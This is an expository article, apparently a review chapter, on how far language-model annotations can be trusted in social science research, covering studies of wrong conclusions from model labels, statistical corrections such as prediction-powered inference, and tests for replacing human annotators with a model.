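*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated the same problem with 10,000 patient records. Annotators checked each record for a bad reaction to an antibiotic, and the true effect of the drug was 1.0 on the scale that logistic regression uses. An annotator who mislabelled a random 15% of the records produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 93.6% of the time, but its mistakes were mostly missed reactions among patients on the new drug, and its estimate was 0.37. A third was right 93.8% of the time but missed reactions mostly in the comparison group, and its estimate was 1.43. The two more accurate annotators therefore produced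 estimates further from the true effect than the first annotator did, one too low and the other too high.

They then reran two published studies with labels from eight openly downloadable models. In a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American elementary schools, trained raters' scores for the children's essays had given an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. All eight effects were statistically significant, so researchers using any of the models would still have concluded that the programme worked, but the estimated size of the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with the human raters (a correlation of 0.73), yet Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closer to the original effect.

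The other study was about Russian state television. Crowd workers' labels had shown that news reports mention Russian officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Some of the models reproduced this finding, but two of the eight gave the opposite result. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B gave opposite results and disagreed about half of the news fragments. Since the original labels came from crowd workers, the reanalysis doesn't settle which result is right, but it does show that a researcher could have published either one, depending on which model she used.

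### Wrong conclusions across 37 tasks

Two studies are too few to show how common this is. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task. They used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses that a social scientist might have. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones, and whether tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem.

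For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. They distinguished four kinds of error. The table gives the rates for GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk, and for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that had the highest.

| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
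|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The model's labels show a difference that the human labels don't | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | The model's labels miss a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Type S | Both show a difference, but in opposite directions | 4% | 16% |
| Type M | Both show the same direction, but the sizes differ (average deviation) | 41% | 77% |

The overall risk is the average of the Type I error rate, for hypotheses where no difference exists, and the combined Type II and Type S error rate, for hypotheses where one does. It was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama 3.2 1B, which was only slightly better than assigning labels at random (53%).

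The larger model missed far fewer differences but produced just as many false ones. Across all 18 models, the Type I rate stayed between 26% and 33% and varied little with model size. Effect sizes were also unreliable. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was within 10% of the human figure in only 2.7% of cases.

Some of the errors behind the 31% figure may come from trivial changes in the labels, because a hypothesis counts as having no difference even if the human labels fall just short of statistical significance. Near the usual threshold of p = 0.05, Type I errors approached 70%. A second team of human coders would presumably have changed some of those conclusions too. The study compares models with random labels but not with a second human team, so it doesn't show how much of the 31% is specific to models. Wrong conclusions were also common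 far from the threshold, however, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates remain largely stable when they allow for uncertainty in the human results.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

To find out what makes errors more likely, they fitted a regression to all the combinations of hypothesis, model and prompt, and divided the explained variation among the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Share of the explained variation |
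|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference to find | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
| How close the result was to the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| The accuracy of the labels (F1) | 7.7% |
| The model, apart from its accuracy | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.1% |
| Detailed rather than brief instructions | 0.01% |

The remaining 2% comes from accuracy mattering more for some tasks and models than for others. All these causes together explained only about 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, so even a researcher who knew them all couldn't reliably predict which of her findings would be wrong. The low figures for prompts slightly understate their effect, because if a better prompt makes the labels more accurate, the regression counts the improvement under accuracy.

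More accurate labeling led to fewer wrong conclusions on average. Conclusions were wrong more than 40% of the time when F1 was below 0.5. But on one task involving essays, a model with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this by trying many combinations of model and prompt and reporting only the one that gave the desired result. At least one combination produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no difference, and at least one reversed the difference for 68% of those where there was one. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes that researchers commit to an analysis with the next model, which they have not been able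 to try.

### Does human agreement make a task safe?

Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a task's human annotators agreed and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it, so model labels may not be safe even where people agree. Models that passed a statistical test for replacing an individual annotator could also lead to wrong conclusions.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models and people have trouble with the same texts, which Nakamura and colleagues reported a year later. But the 2025 study could hardly have detected such a link, because it excluded texts that annotators disagreed about in order to have a clean answer key. Agreement on many of the tasks was therefore perfect (a Krippendorff's alpha of 1), which left little variation to analyze. The two studies also measured different things. The 2025 study compared whole tasks by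 whether the research conclusions held, while Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within a task by whether the labels matched.

Removing the disputed texts makes the 2025 result more worrying, because ambiguity can't be the main explanation for errors on texts that people agreed about. This applies only to the datasets in which several people had labelled each text. Many of the others had only one label per text, and some of their texts were probably ambiguous.

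The study's main limitation today is its use of models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, all far behind those of late 2026. Current models are more accurate and presumably miss fewer real differences. It is less clear that they produce fewer false differences, since the Type I error rate hardly improved between the weakest and strongest models in the study.

### A hundred human labels

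The simplest protection is to have people label a random sample and use only those labels. When Baumann and colleagues tested this with just 100 human labels, the analyses found false differences about 10% of the time. When they used model labels for the whole dataset and replaced a sample of them with human ones, the rate was 30% to 38%. So 100 human labels controlled false positives better than up to 10,000 model labels per task.

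A small sample is safe partly because it seldom produces a statistically significant result. Suppose the researcher comparing the two forums has people label 50 posts from each. The standard error of the gap is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 8.6 points, so a true gap of 10 points would be significant only about one time in five. With 500 posts from each forum, it would be significant 96% of the time.

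With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. The design somewhat favours this result because some datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts, so the 1,000 human labels covered more than half of the data that defined the right answer.

### Correcting the estimate with a checked sample

Researchers can also use a human sample to measure the model's errors and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea, which is older in survey statistics. For a percentage, the estimate is

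estimate = model's rate in the large set − (model's rate − human rate in the checked sample)

Suppose a model marks 31% of 10,000 posts as hostile. People then check a separate random sample of 500 posts from the same source. The model marks 32% of these as hostile and the people mark 30%, so the model overcounts by about 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 31 − 2 = 29%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

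standard error = √(variance of (model label − human label) / n + variance of model labels / N)

Here n is the number of checked posts (500) and N is the number of other posts (10,000). If the model and the people disagree on 12% of the checked posts, the difference between their labels is 1 or −1 on those posts and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.02² ≈ 0.12. The variance of the model's labels is 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21. The standard error is √(0.12 / 500 + 0.21 / 10,000), or about 1.6 points.

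| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 31% | 0.5 points | 30.1% to 31.9% |
| Human labels alone | 30% | 2.0 points | 26.0% to 34.0% |
| Corrected estimate | 29% | 1.6 points | 25.8% to 32.2% |

The interval from the model labels alone is very narrow because it does not account for the model's mistakes. If the true rate is 29%, that interval excludes it. The corrected interval accounts for the mistakes and is still narrower than the one from human labels alone.

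The benefit depends on how often the model agrees with people. In this example, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone if the two disagreed on more than about 20% of posts. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (model's rate in the large set − model's rate in the checked sample)

The formula doesn't use the model when λ = 0 and gives the original correction when λ = 1. The method chooses λ from the data. In the example, the best λ is about 0.67, which gives 30 + 0.67 × (31 − 32) = 29.3% and reduces the standard error to 1.5 points.

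### How many human labels to collect

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for planning. If the model has labelled a very large set of texts, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the example, that correlation is 0.72 and its square is 0.52, so the researcher needs about half as many human labels as she would without the model.

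For a comparison of two groups, the number of human labels needed per group is

n = [V_A (1 − ρ_A²) + V_B (1 − ρ_B²)] / S²

V is the variance of the human labels in each group, ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones, and S is the largest acceptable standard error. For an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference at the usual significance level, S is that difference divided by 2.8.

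The model that ranked the two forums in the wrong order produces labels that correlate with the true ones at 0.69 in forum A and 0.51 in forum B. By the formula, the researcher needs about 290 human labels per forum without the model and about 180 with it to detect the 10-point gap with 80% probability. The model can therefore reduce the human labeling by over a third, even though its uncorrected labels reverse the result. The correction works because she checks posts in each forum separately, which shows her that false alarms are more common in forum B.

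### Corrections for regressions

Many studies also control for other variables, such as a post's date or its author's age. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, makes this possible by giving every text a corrected label. It first trains a simple statistical model on the checked texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and the other variables. Each text then receives

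corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being checked

Texts that nobody checked keep their predicted label. Suppose each post has a 5% chance of being checked, and the model's prediction for one post is 0.3. If a person checks that post and labels it hostile (1), its corrected label is 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / 0.05 = 14.3. That number is meaningless for a single post, but the corrected labels are right on average. The post would keep its 0.3 in 95% of possible samples and get 14.3 in the other 5%, which averages to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, the correct value for a hostile post. The researcher can then run an ordinary regression on the corrected labels. In tests on 18 social science tasks, the estimates had little bias, and the confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

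Confidence-driven inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, has people check more of the texts that the language model is likely to have mislabeled. The language model gives a confidence score for each label, and a second model uses these scores and the labels checked so far to predict where the errors are. Texts that were more likely to be chosen for checking then count for less in the calculation. Without this weighting, the checked sample would overstate the language model's error rate.

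These corrections require every text to have a known chance of being checked, so a researcher can't simply use whichever texts her assistants have already read. She also has to keep the checked texts separate from those used to develop the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for both makes the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Using the 500 checked posts both to choose the best-scoring prompt and to make the correction would carry a similar risk.

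The corrections also rely on the human labels being correct. If the people who check forum B mistake teasing for hostility as often as the model does, the corrected estimate will have the same error.

### The price in missed effects

Baumann and colleagues found that with 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered the false positive rate to the 5% that the significance test is supposed to allow, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without a correction.

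Much of this loss is unavoidable. The uncorrected analysis is very sensitive to both real and false differences because it treats 10,000 model labels as 10,000 correct observations. In the worked example, 500 checked posts combined with 10,000 model labels are about as informative as 800 human labels, or nearly 1,000 with the best weight.

It is more surprising that human labels alone did better overall than the corrected methods, since a correction is supposed to add information. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) suggests part of the reason. It compared several methods on datasets in which every text already had a human label, so it could measure how far each estimate was from the right one. The table gives the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points, for two of the datasets. The corrected methods and the human-only method used 300 human labels for hate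 speech and 450 for protests.

| Dataset and model | Model labels alone | Plain correction | Correction with a trained prediction | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.86 | 5.99 | 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.51 | 5.67 | 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protests, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.98 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protests, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.47 | 5.34 | 4.26 | 5.19 |

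In all four rows, human labels alone did better than the plain correction, which uses the model's labels at full weight, but worse than the version with a trained prediction, as in design-based supervised learning. So a correction can make poor use of human labels if it relies too much on the model. This doesn't fully explain the 2025 result, because that study also tested methods that adjust how much they rely on the model. However, its models were weaker, and fitting an adjustment to only 100 human labels is difficult.

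For the protest data, the uncorrected labels of both recent models came closest to the right answer. A good model's bias can be smaller than the random error from a few hundred human labels. But the researcher wouldn't know this without checking, and her confidence intervals wouldn't account for the bias. The intervals from the version with a trained prediction contained the right value 93% to 95% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

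### Keeping the model's probabilities

*Beyond Hard Labels* mainly examines whether researchers lose useful information when they record only the model's chosen label. A model might give one news sentence a 55% probability of being opinion and another 95%. Both get the label "opinion", although people are more likely to disagree about the first.

Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of every category for 3,575 news sentences, 2,974 online comments and 4,271 reports of protests. They kept the probabilities and also derived an ordinal label for each text from them, so the two versions differed only in how much of the model's answer they preserved.

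The probabilities gave better regression results than the labels in only five of nine combinations of dataset and model without a correction, but in all nine with one. The typical error fell by 3% to 21% with the plain correction, and by 0.6% to 4% with a trained prediction, which had already removed some of the same error.

A researcher using the trained version could reach the same precision with 6% to 12% fewer human labels for the news sentences and 7% to 11% fewer for the protests. For the hate speech comments, the reduction ranged from zero to about 6%, depending on the model. These gains are modest but require no extra human work.

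This works even if the probabilities are inaccurate. A model that assigns 95% when it should assign 80% still helps, as long as its higher probabilities go with more human votes for the label. They generally did for news sentences that the models labeled factual or opinion. Sentences labeled mixed showed no clear pattern, perhaps because "mixed" can mean either that a sentence contains both fact and opinion or that it is hard to classify.

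### Bounds for texts without a single right label

All of these corrections assume that every text has one right label, which isn't true of texts that the codebook leaves ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating how much the result could change if researchers labeled those texts differently.

For a simple percentage, the lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper bound counts every one as "yes". Suppose 200 texts include 24 ambiguous ones, and 50 of the other 176 are positive. The share of positives is between 50/200 = 25% and 74/200 = 37%. The range is as wide as the share of ambiguous texts, here 12 points. Clearer labeling rules can narrow it, but collecting more texts of the same kind won't.

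Ambiguous texts make a difference between two groups more uncertain than a single rate, because both groups' rates are uncertain. Suppose 12% of the texts in each group are ambiguous, and that 24% of all texts in group A and 14% in group B are clearly positive. Group A's rate could be anywhere from 24% to 36%, and group B's from 14% to 26%. Group A's rate could therefore be as much as 22 points higher than group B's or as much as 2 points lower.

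Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. They reviewed 200 random speech segments and judged 24 ambiguous. For all 4,525 segments, they used disagreement among seven models as a rough indicator of ambiguity, and used the 200 reviewed segments to correct this indicator, as prediction-powered inference corrects labels.

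They then estimated how the five permanent members of the Security Council and the small island states differed from other countries. The uncorrected model labels and design-based supervised learning gave much more precise estimates than the bounds. But the bounds showed that different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of an estimate.

The bounds show how far the estimate would move if someone labeled every ambiguous segment in whichever way pushed it furthest. No sensible coder would do that, but a single rule can push many labels in the same direction. For example, if small island states most often call climate change a threat to their survival, then deciding whether such language counts as "security" changes mostly their labels. The extremes are still unlikely, and the method doesn't identify which values inside the range are more plausible.

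The bounds also depend on who decides that a text is ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever another label would be defensible, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow. A cautious reviewer can therefore produce a range too wide to support any conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues recommend improving the codebook first and using the bounds only for the ambiguity that remains.

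## Statistical tests for replacing annotators with a model

Corrections repair an estimate after a model has labelled the texts, but researchers often want to know beforehand whether the model is good enough to replace an annotator. Most papers report a kappa or an F1 score, and neither has an agreed pass mark. An alpha of 0.5 between a model and people would be higher than the linguistics students' agreement with each other on the TED talks, but it would be poor for judging whether two pieces of code have the same goal, where people reached 0.83. People don't match the majority label perfectly either, so a model's score is hard to interpret until someone has scored people in the same way. Even then, a small difference between the model's score and people's scores on 100 texts may be due to chance.

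*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test that the model passes or fails. The test, called the alt-test, needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

### Leaving one annotator out

The researcher sets one annotator aside and scores both that annotator and the model against the remaining annotators. On each item, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. If they all called a post hateful, and the model did too but the excluded annotator didn't, the model was closer to them on that post. If the model and the excluded annotator gave the same label, they tie. For numerical ratings, the score is instead the typical distance from the remaining annotators' ratings.

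Suppose that out of 100 items, the model is closer on 16, the person is closer on 12, and they tie on the other 72. A tie counts for both, so the model is at least as close as the person on 88% of items, and the person is at least as close as the model on 84%.

The next step is a t-test on the difference. Each item counts as 1 if the person was closer, −1 if the model was, and 0 for a tie. The mean of these values is −0.04 and their standard deviation s is 0.53. The test statistic is

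t = (mean difference − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items and ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. With an allowance of 0.1, t = (−0.04 − 0.1) / 0.053 = −2.64. A result this low would occur about 0.5% of the time if the person's true advantage were as large as the allowance, so the model wins. With no allowance, t = −0.04 / 0.053 = −0.75. The probability is then about 23%, so the model doesn't win.

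The researcher repeats the comparison with each annotator left out in turn. Several tests give luck several chances, and these tests also depend on each other because they share annotators. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with

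cutoff = (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three annotators, the cutoffs are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The procedure finds the largest p-value at or below its cutoff and counts that comparison, and all those with smaller p-values, as wins. If the three p-values are 0.005, 0.04 and 0.20, the model beats two of the three annotators at the ordinary 5% level but only one after the correction.

The winning rate is the share of annotators that the model beats, and the model passes if the rate is at least 0.5. In this example the rate is one in three, so the model fails. With three annotators, the rate can take only four values. To rank several models, Calderon and colleagues prefer the average share of items on which a model is at least as close as the annotator. That share was 88% in the comparison above, but it is easy to overrate because ties made up 72 of the 88 percentage points.

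### Who should set the allowance?

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because they are expensive, so replacing them with a model saves more. This also means the model is allowed to fall furthest short of the most skilled annotators.

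An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose an expert is strictly closer to the other experts on 18 of 100 items, and the model is strictly closer on 8. Then t = (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.050 = −1.99, with a p-value just under 0.025. If all three comparisons gave this result, every p-value would be below the last cutoff of 0.027. The model would pass with a winning rate of 1, although each expert was closer more than twice as often as the model.

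The choice of allowance often decides the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, all four passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05. They accept any value the researcher can reasonably justify, and they list the consequences of annotation mistakes as one consideration. But those mistakes may harm someone other than the researcher who gets the savings, such as a patient whose skin lesion a model has rated. It would be safer to agree on the allowance with the people who will rely on the labels, and to fix it before anyone has seen the model's results. Researchers could also report the smallest allowance at which the model passes, which is about 0.05 for the single comparison worked out above, before the correction for multiple tests.

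### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt. Two of the models couldn't process images, so they used only the other four for the last two tasks.

| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
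| Sentiment about food, service, noise and ambiance | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| How two associated words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
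| Quality of news summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. Results also differed within tasks. On skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt usually helped. In repeated tests with three annotators and 100 items, GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on the news summaries rose from 0 to 0.77. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worsened results in 45% of cases.

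The news summaries also showed a flaw in the method. Mistral 7B had the highest average advantage of the six models, although its ratings hardly correlated with the experts' (0.12). The experts rated four qualities, and on one of them, consistency with the article, the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s, so it constantly tied with the experts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered "5" would pass the test.

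The paper's remedy weights each item by one divided by the share of items with the same majority label, so that all labels count equally overall. This greatly reduces the effective sample size when labels are very uneven. Among the majority ratings for consistency, 2% were 1, 7% were 2 and 2% were 3. By the paper's formula, 100 such items carry about as much information as 14 equally weighted ones, so a researcher would need several hundred items to use the correction on data like these.

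### Errors that the test misses

The alt-test measures correctness only by agreement with the other annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible model by this standard always gives the majority label. If all the annotators mistake a dialect phrase for an insult, a model that labels the phrase correctly scores lower than one that makes the same mistake.

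A model can also pass with mistakes that people don't make, if the mistakes are concentrated in a small group of texts. In the earlier example, a model labels 900 standard posts correctly and 100 dialect posts incorrectly, while each person mislabels a random 10% of all posts. With three annotators, the model is closer to the other two than the excluded person is on 7.4% of posts, nearly all of them standard posts that the person got wrong. The person is closer on another 7.4%, nearly all of them in dialect. The average difference is zero, so with an allowance of 0.1 and a typical sample of 100 posts, the model beats all three people. Testing the dialect posts separately would reveal the model's mistakes, but a random sample of 100 contains only about ten dialect posts.

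Researchers can also mislead themselves, or others, by choosing weak annotators. In the standard test, the model usually fails if the annotators are inconsistent, because the comparisons are too noisy. The risk is greater in a variant for projects that can afford only one expert. This variant compares how well the model and non-experts match the expert's labels, so incompetent non-experts make any model look good. Calderon and colleagues offer no statistical protection against this, but ask researchers to publish the annotations and describe the annotators.

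A pass is also easy to overinterpret, because the test compares the model with one annotator at a time, while many datasets use the majority vote of three. If three people are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Replacing all three with a model exactly as good as one of them would raise the error rate from 2.8% to 10%. This may partly explain the finding by Baumann and colleagues that models passing a replacement test can still lead to wrong research conclusions.

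### A version for crowdsourced labels

The alt-test uses each annotator's labels separately, and each annotator should label at least 30 items. In many crowdsourcing projects, workers label only a few items, or the published data don't identify the workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. All three inventors of the alt-test are among its authors, so it is not an independent assessment.

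The new test measures how much the agreement of the whole group changes when the model replaces one person. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the draws. The default margin is 10% of the disagreement among people. If their alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, and alpha must fall by less than 0.04. If their alpha is 0.90, the limit is 0.01. The allowed drop is therefore smallest where people are most reliable, which reverses the tendency of the older rule.

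Omar and colleagues chose the 10% using simulations in which they knew the right labels. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of simulated models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted more good models than the alt-test did. The simulated annotators mostly made simple random errors, so the test may perform worse on real data.

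One real dataset, made up of small photographs of animals and vehicles, allows a similar check because it has independent correct labels. People label the photographs with 94% accuracy. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on them. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised this to 95 (47%), but some of the increase may be luck, since each extra prompt is another chance to pass. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.90) and replacing one of them with a model lowered alpha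 to 0.61 at best.

When human annotators barely agree with each other, passing the test is not evidence that a model can replace them. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the annotators (alpha) fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

They also ran the test separately for groups of annotators. On DICES-350, the chatbot safety data, four models passed when all the annotators were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups, because the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Testing by group requires at least three labels per item from every group, and researchers must identify the right groups. It would not help with the dialect posts unless speakers of the dialect were among the annotators.

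### Testing for equivalence

A model can pass both the alt-test and the AltRA-Test by agreeing with people better than they agree with each other. This is a drawback for researchers who want to preserve the spread of human opinion. A model therefore fails the replacement test from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* if it lowers the group's agreement or raises it substantially.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that agreement stays about the same when a model replaces annotators, because a small study may find no difference for lack of data. Equivalence testing instead assumes that the difference is larger than some margin and requires evidence against that assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large drop and one to rule out a large rise. The paper sets the margin as a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of human annotators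 who labelled the same items.

GPT-4o mini replaced each person in turn. The table gives the average alpha for 100 films and 100 political statements.

| | Film ratings | Truth of political claims |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| One person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| One person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the model's two p-values | 0.004 | 0.155 |

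The model's failure on political claims probably reflects an unstable margin more than anything the model did, although the paper attributes it to the knowledge and political awareness that fact-checking requires. On these claims, the model changed alpha by only 0.002, and even random labels changed it by only 0.008. Both changes are well inside the average margin, but the margin varied greatly between repetitions (0.034 ± 0.030). In some repetitions it was probably close to zero, so almost nothing could have passed.

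The paper also shows that the effect of replacing one annotator is inversely proportional to the number of annotators. The political data had 43 annotators, so any single replacement was bound to be hard to notice.

The p-values are also a problem, because the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the items 300 times and then ran a t-test that treated the resampled alphas as separate observations. Resampling more times makes the result of such a test look more certain without adding any data. AltRA-Test avoids this by basing its result directly on the spread of the resampled values. It also has an equivalence version for studies of disagreement, which did at least as well as the older test in simulations.

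### How many people is a model worth?

Sean Trott's *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024) proposes the "number needed to beat", the number of people whose averaged judgements are as good as the model's, measured against the average of a large human sample. Researchers can use it to estimate how many annotators a model could replace, which they can't learn from a pass-or-fail test.

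If people's ratings vary independently around the group's average, the model's rating is as accurate as the average of n people's ratings, where n is the variance of one person's rating divided by the model's squared error. For word-similarity ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a model that is typically off by 0.75 points, n = 1.5² / 0.75² = 4. The model would therefore give more accurate data than two ratings per word pair, but less accurate data than ten.

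Estimating how many annotators a model is worth fills a gap left by the replacement tests, which only require a model to match one annotator. But the estimate is an average over items, so a model worth four people overall may be worth less than one on slang. The estimates also can't be added across models. The study of 32 model judges found that the whole panel was worth about two to four people.

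### Validation without human labels

All of these methods need human labels for at least a sample. Hansen (2026) proposes a check that needs none in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper. Hansen argues that human labels are themselves doubtful because annotators tire, change their standards as they go and sometimes pass the work to a chatbot.

The idea comes from statistics, where researchers check an estimated model by how well it reproduces the data. The language model first labels a passage, then writes new passages from a prompt that gives the label and describes the original's topic, length and style. If the label captures something real about the original, the new passages should resemble the original. Hansen measures resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers from which a computer can calculate how similar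 two texts are in meaning.

The check counts only if the model meets two preconditions.

- When the model writes passages for a label and then labels them itself, it must return the same label at least 90% of the time. Hansen calls this annotation backtranslation.
- Passages written for different labels must be distinguishable from each other, which Hansen calls separation.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a paragraph about market risks from a bank's annual report as negative. It then wrote 100 negative paragraphs of the same kind and labelled all of them negative. The original's average similarity to them was 0.623. Hansen calculated how similar the generated negative paragraphs were to each other and set the cutoff at 0.620, the value that 95% of the results exceeded. The label therefore narrowly passed. Generated negative and neutral paragraphs had a similarity of 0.596 to each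 other, so most of the resemblance comes from the shared topic and style, and whether a label passes depends on differences of a few hundredths.

Hansen tried six labelling tasks on five passages, and 21 of the 30 labels passed. Labels for positive, neutral or negative sentiment passed on all five passages, while "clear" or "vague" passed on only two. The first precondition helped find labels that the model couldn't apply consistently. When Claude wrote "mostly negative" passages for two of the texts, it later gave only 5% to 7% of them that label. A researcher can find such inconsistencies in an afternoon, before paying anyone to annotate.

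A larger trial used sentences from financial news that five to eight people had labelled from an investor's point of view. Hansen drew 100 sentences on which all annotators agreed and 100 on which only 50% to 66% of annotators agreed, then dropped any sentences that failed the preconditions.

| | Everyone agreed | 50% to 66% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences left | 84 | 82 |
| Model's label matched the human label | 77 (92%) | 53 (65%) |
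| Passed, when the labels matched | 64 of 77 (83%) | 40 of 53 (75%) |
| Passed, when the labels differed | 5 of 7 (71%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |

Labels that contradicted the human ones usually passed, even where the annotators had been unanimous. Hansen suggests that the model detected things the annotators missed. That is plausible for some sentences, such as an announcement of about €30 million in restructuring costs. The annotators all labelled it neutral, but an investor could well consider it bad news, which is how the model classified it. However, the same figures would result if the method often passed wrong labels, and seven sentences are too few to tell which explanation is right. Attaching wrong labels on purpose and counting how many pass would be more informative.

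### When a model is consistently wrong

A model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong, but Hansen argues that the preconditions catch most such cases. A model that labels cheerful texts as negative but writes gloomy texts when asked for negative ones will fail, because the new passages won't resemble the original. If it writes cheerful texts for every label, separation should fail. The remaining case is a model that consistently swaps the labels, calling cheerful texts negative and writing cheerful texts when asked for negative ones, which Hansen considers highly unlikely.

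The separation check gives less protection than this argument needs. In the published procedure, the researcher measures the similarity between passages for two labels, then sets the cutoff by repeating that measurement with new passages for the same two labels. A model that ignored the labels would pass about 95% of the time, because its first measurement would be typical of the repeated ones. In the trials on the five passages, all 55 separation comparisons passed.

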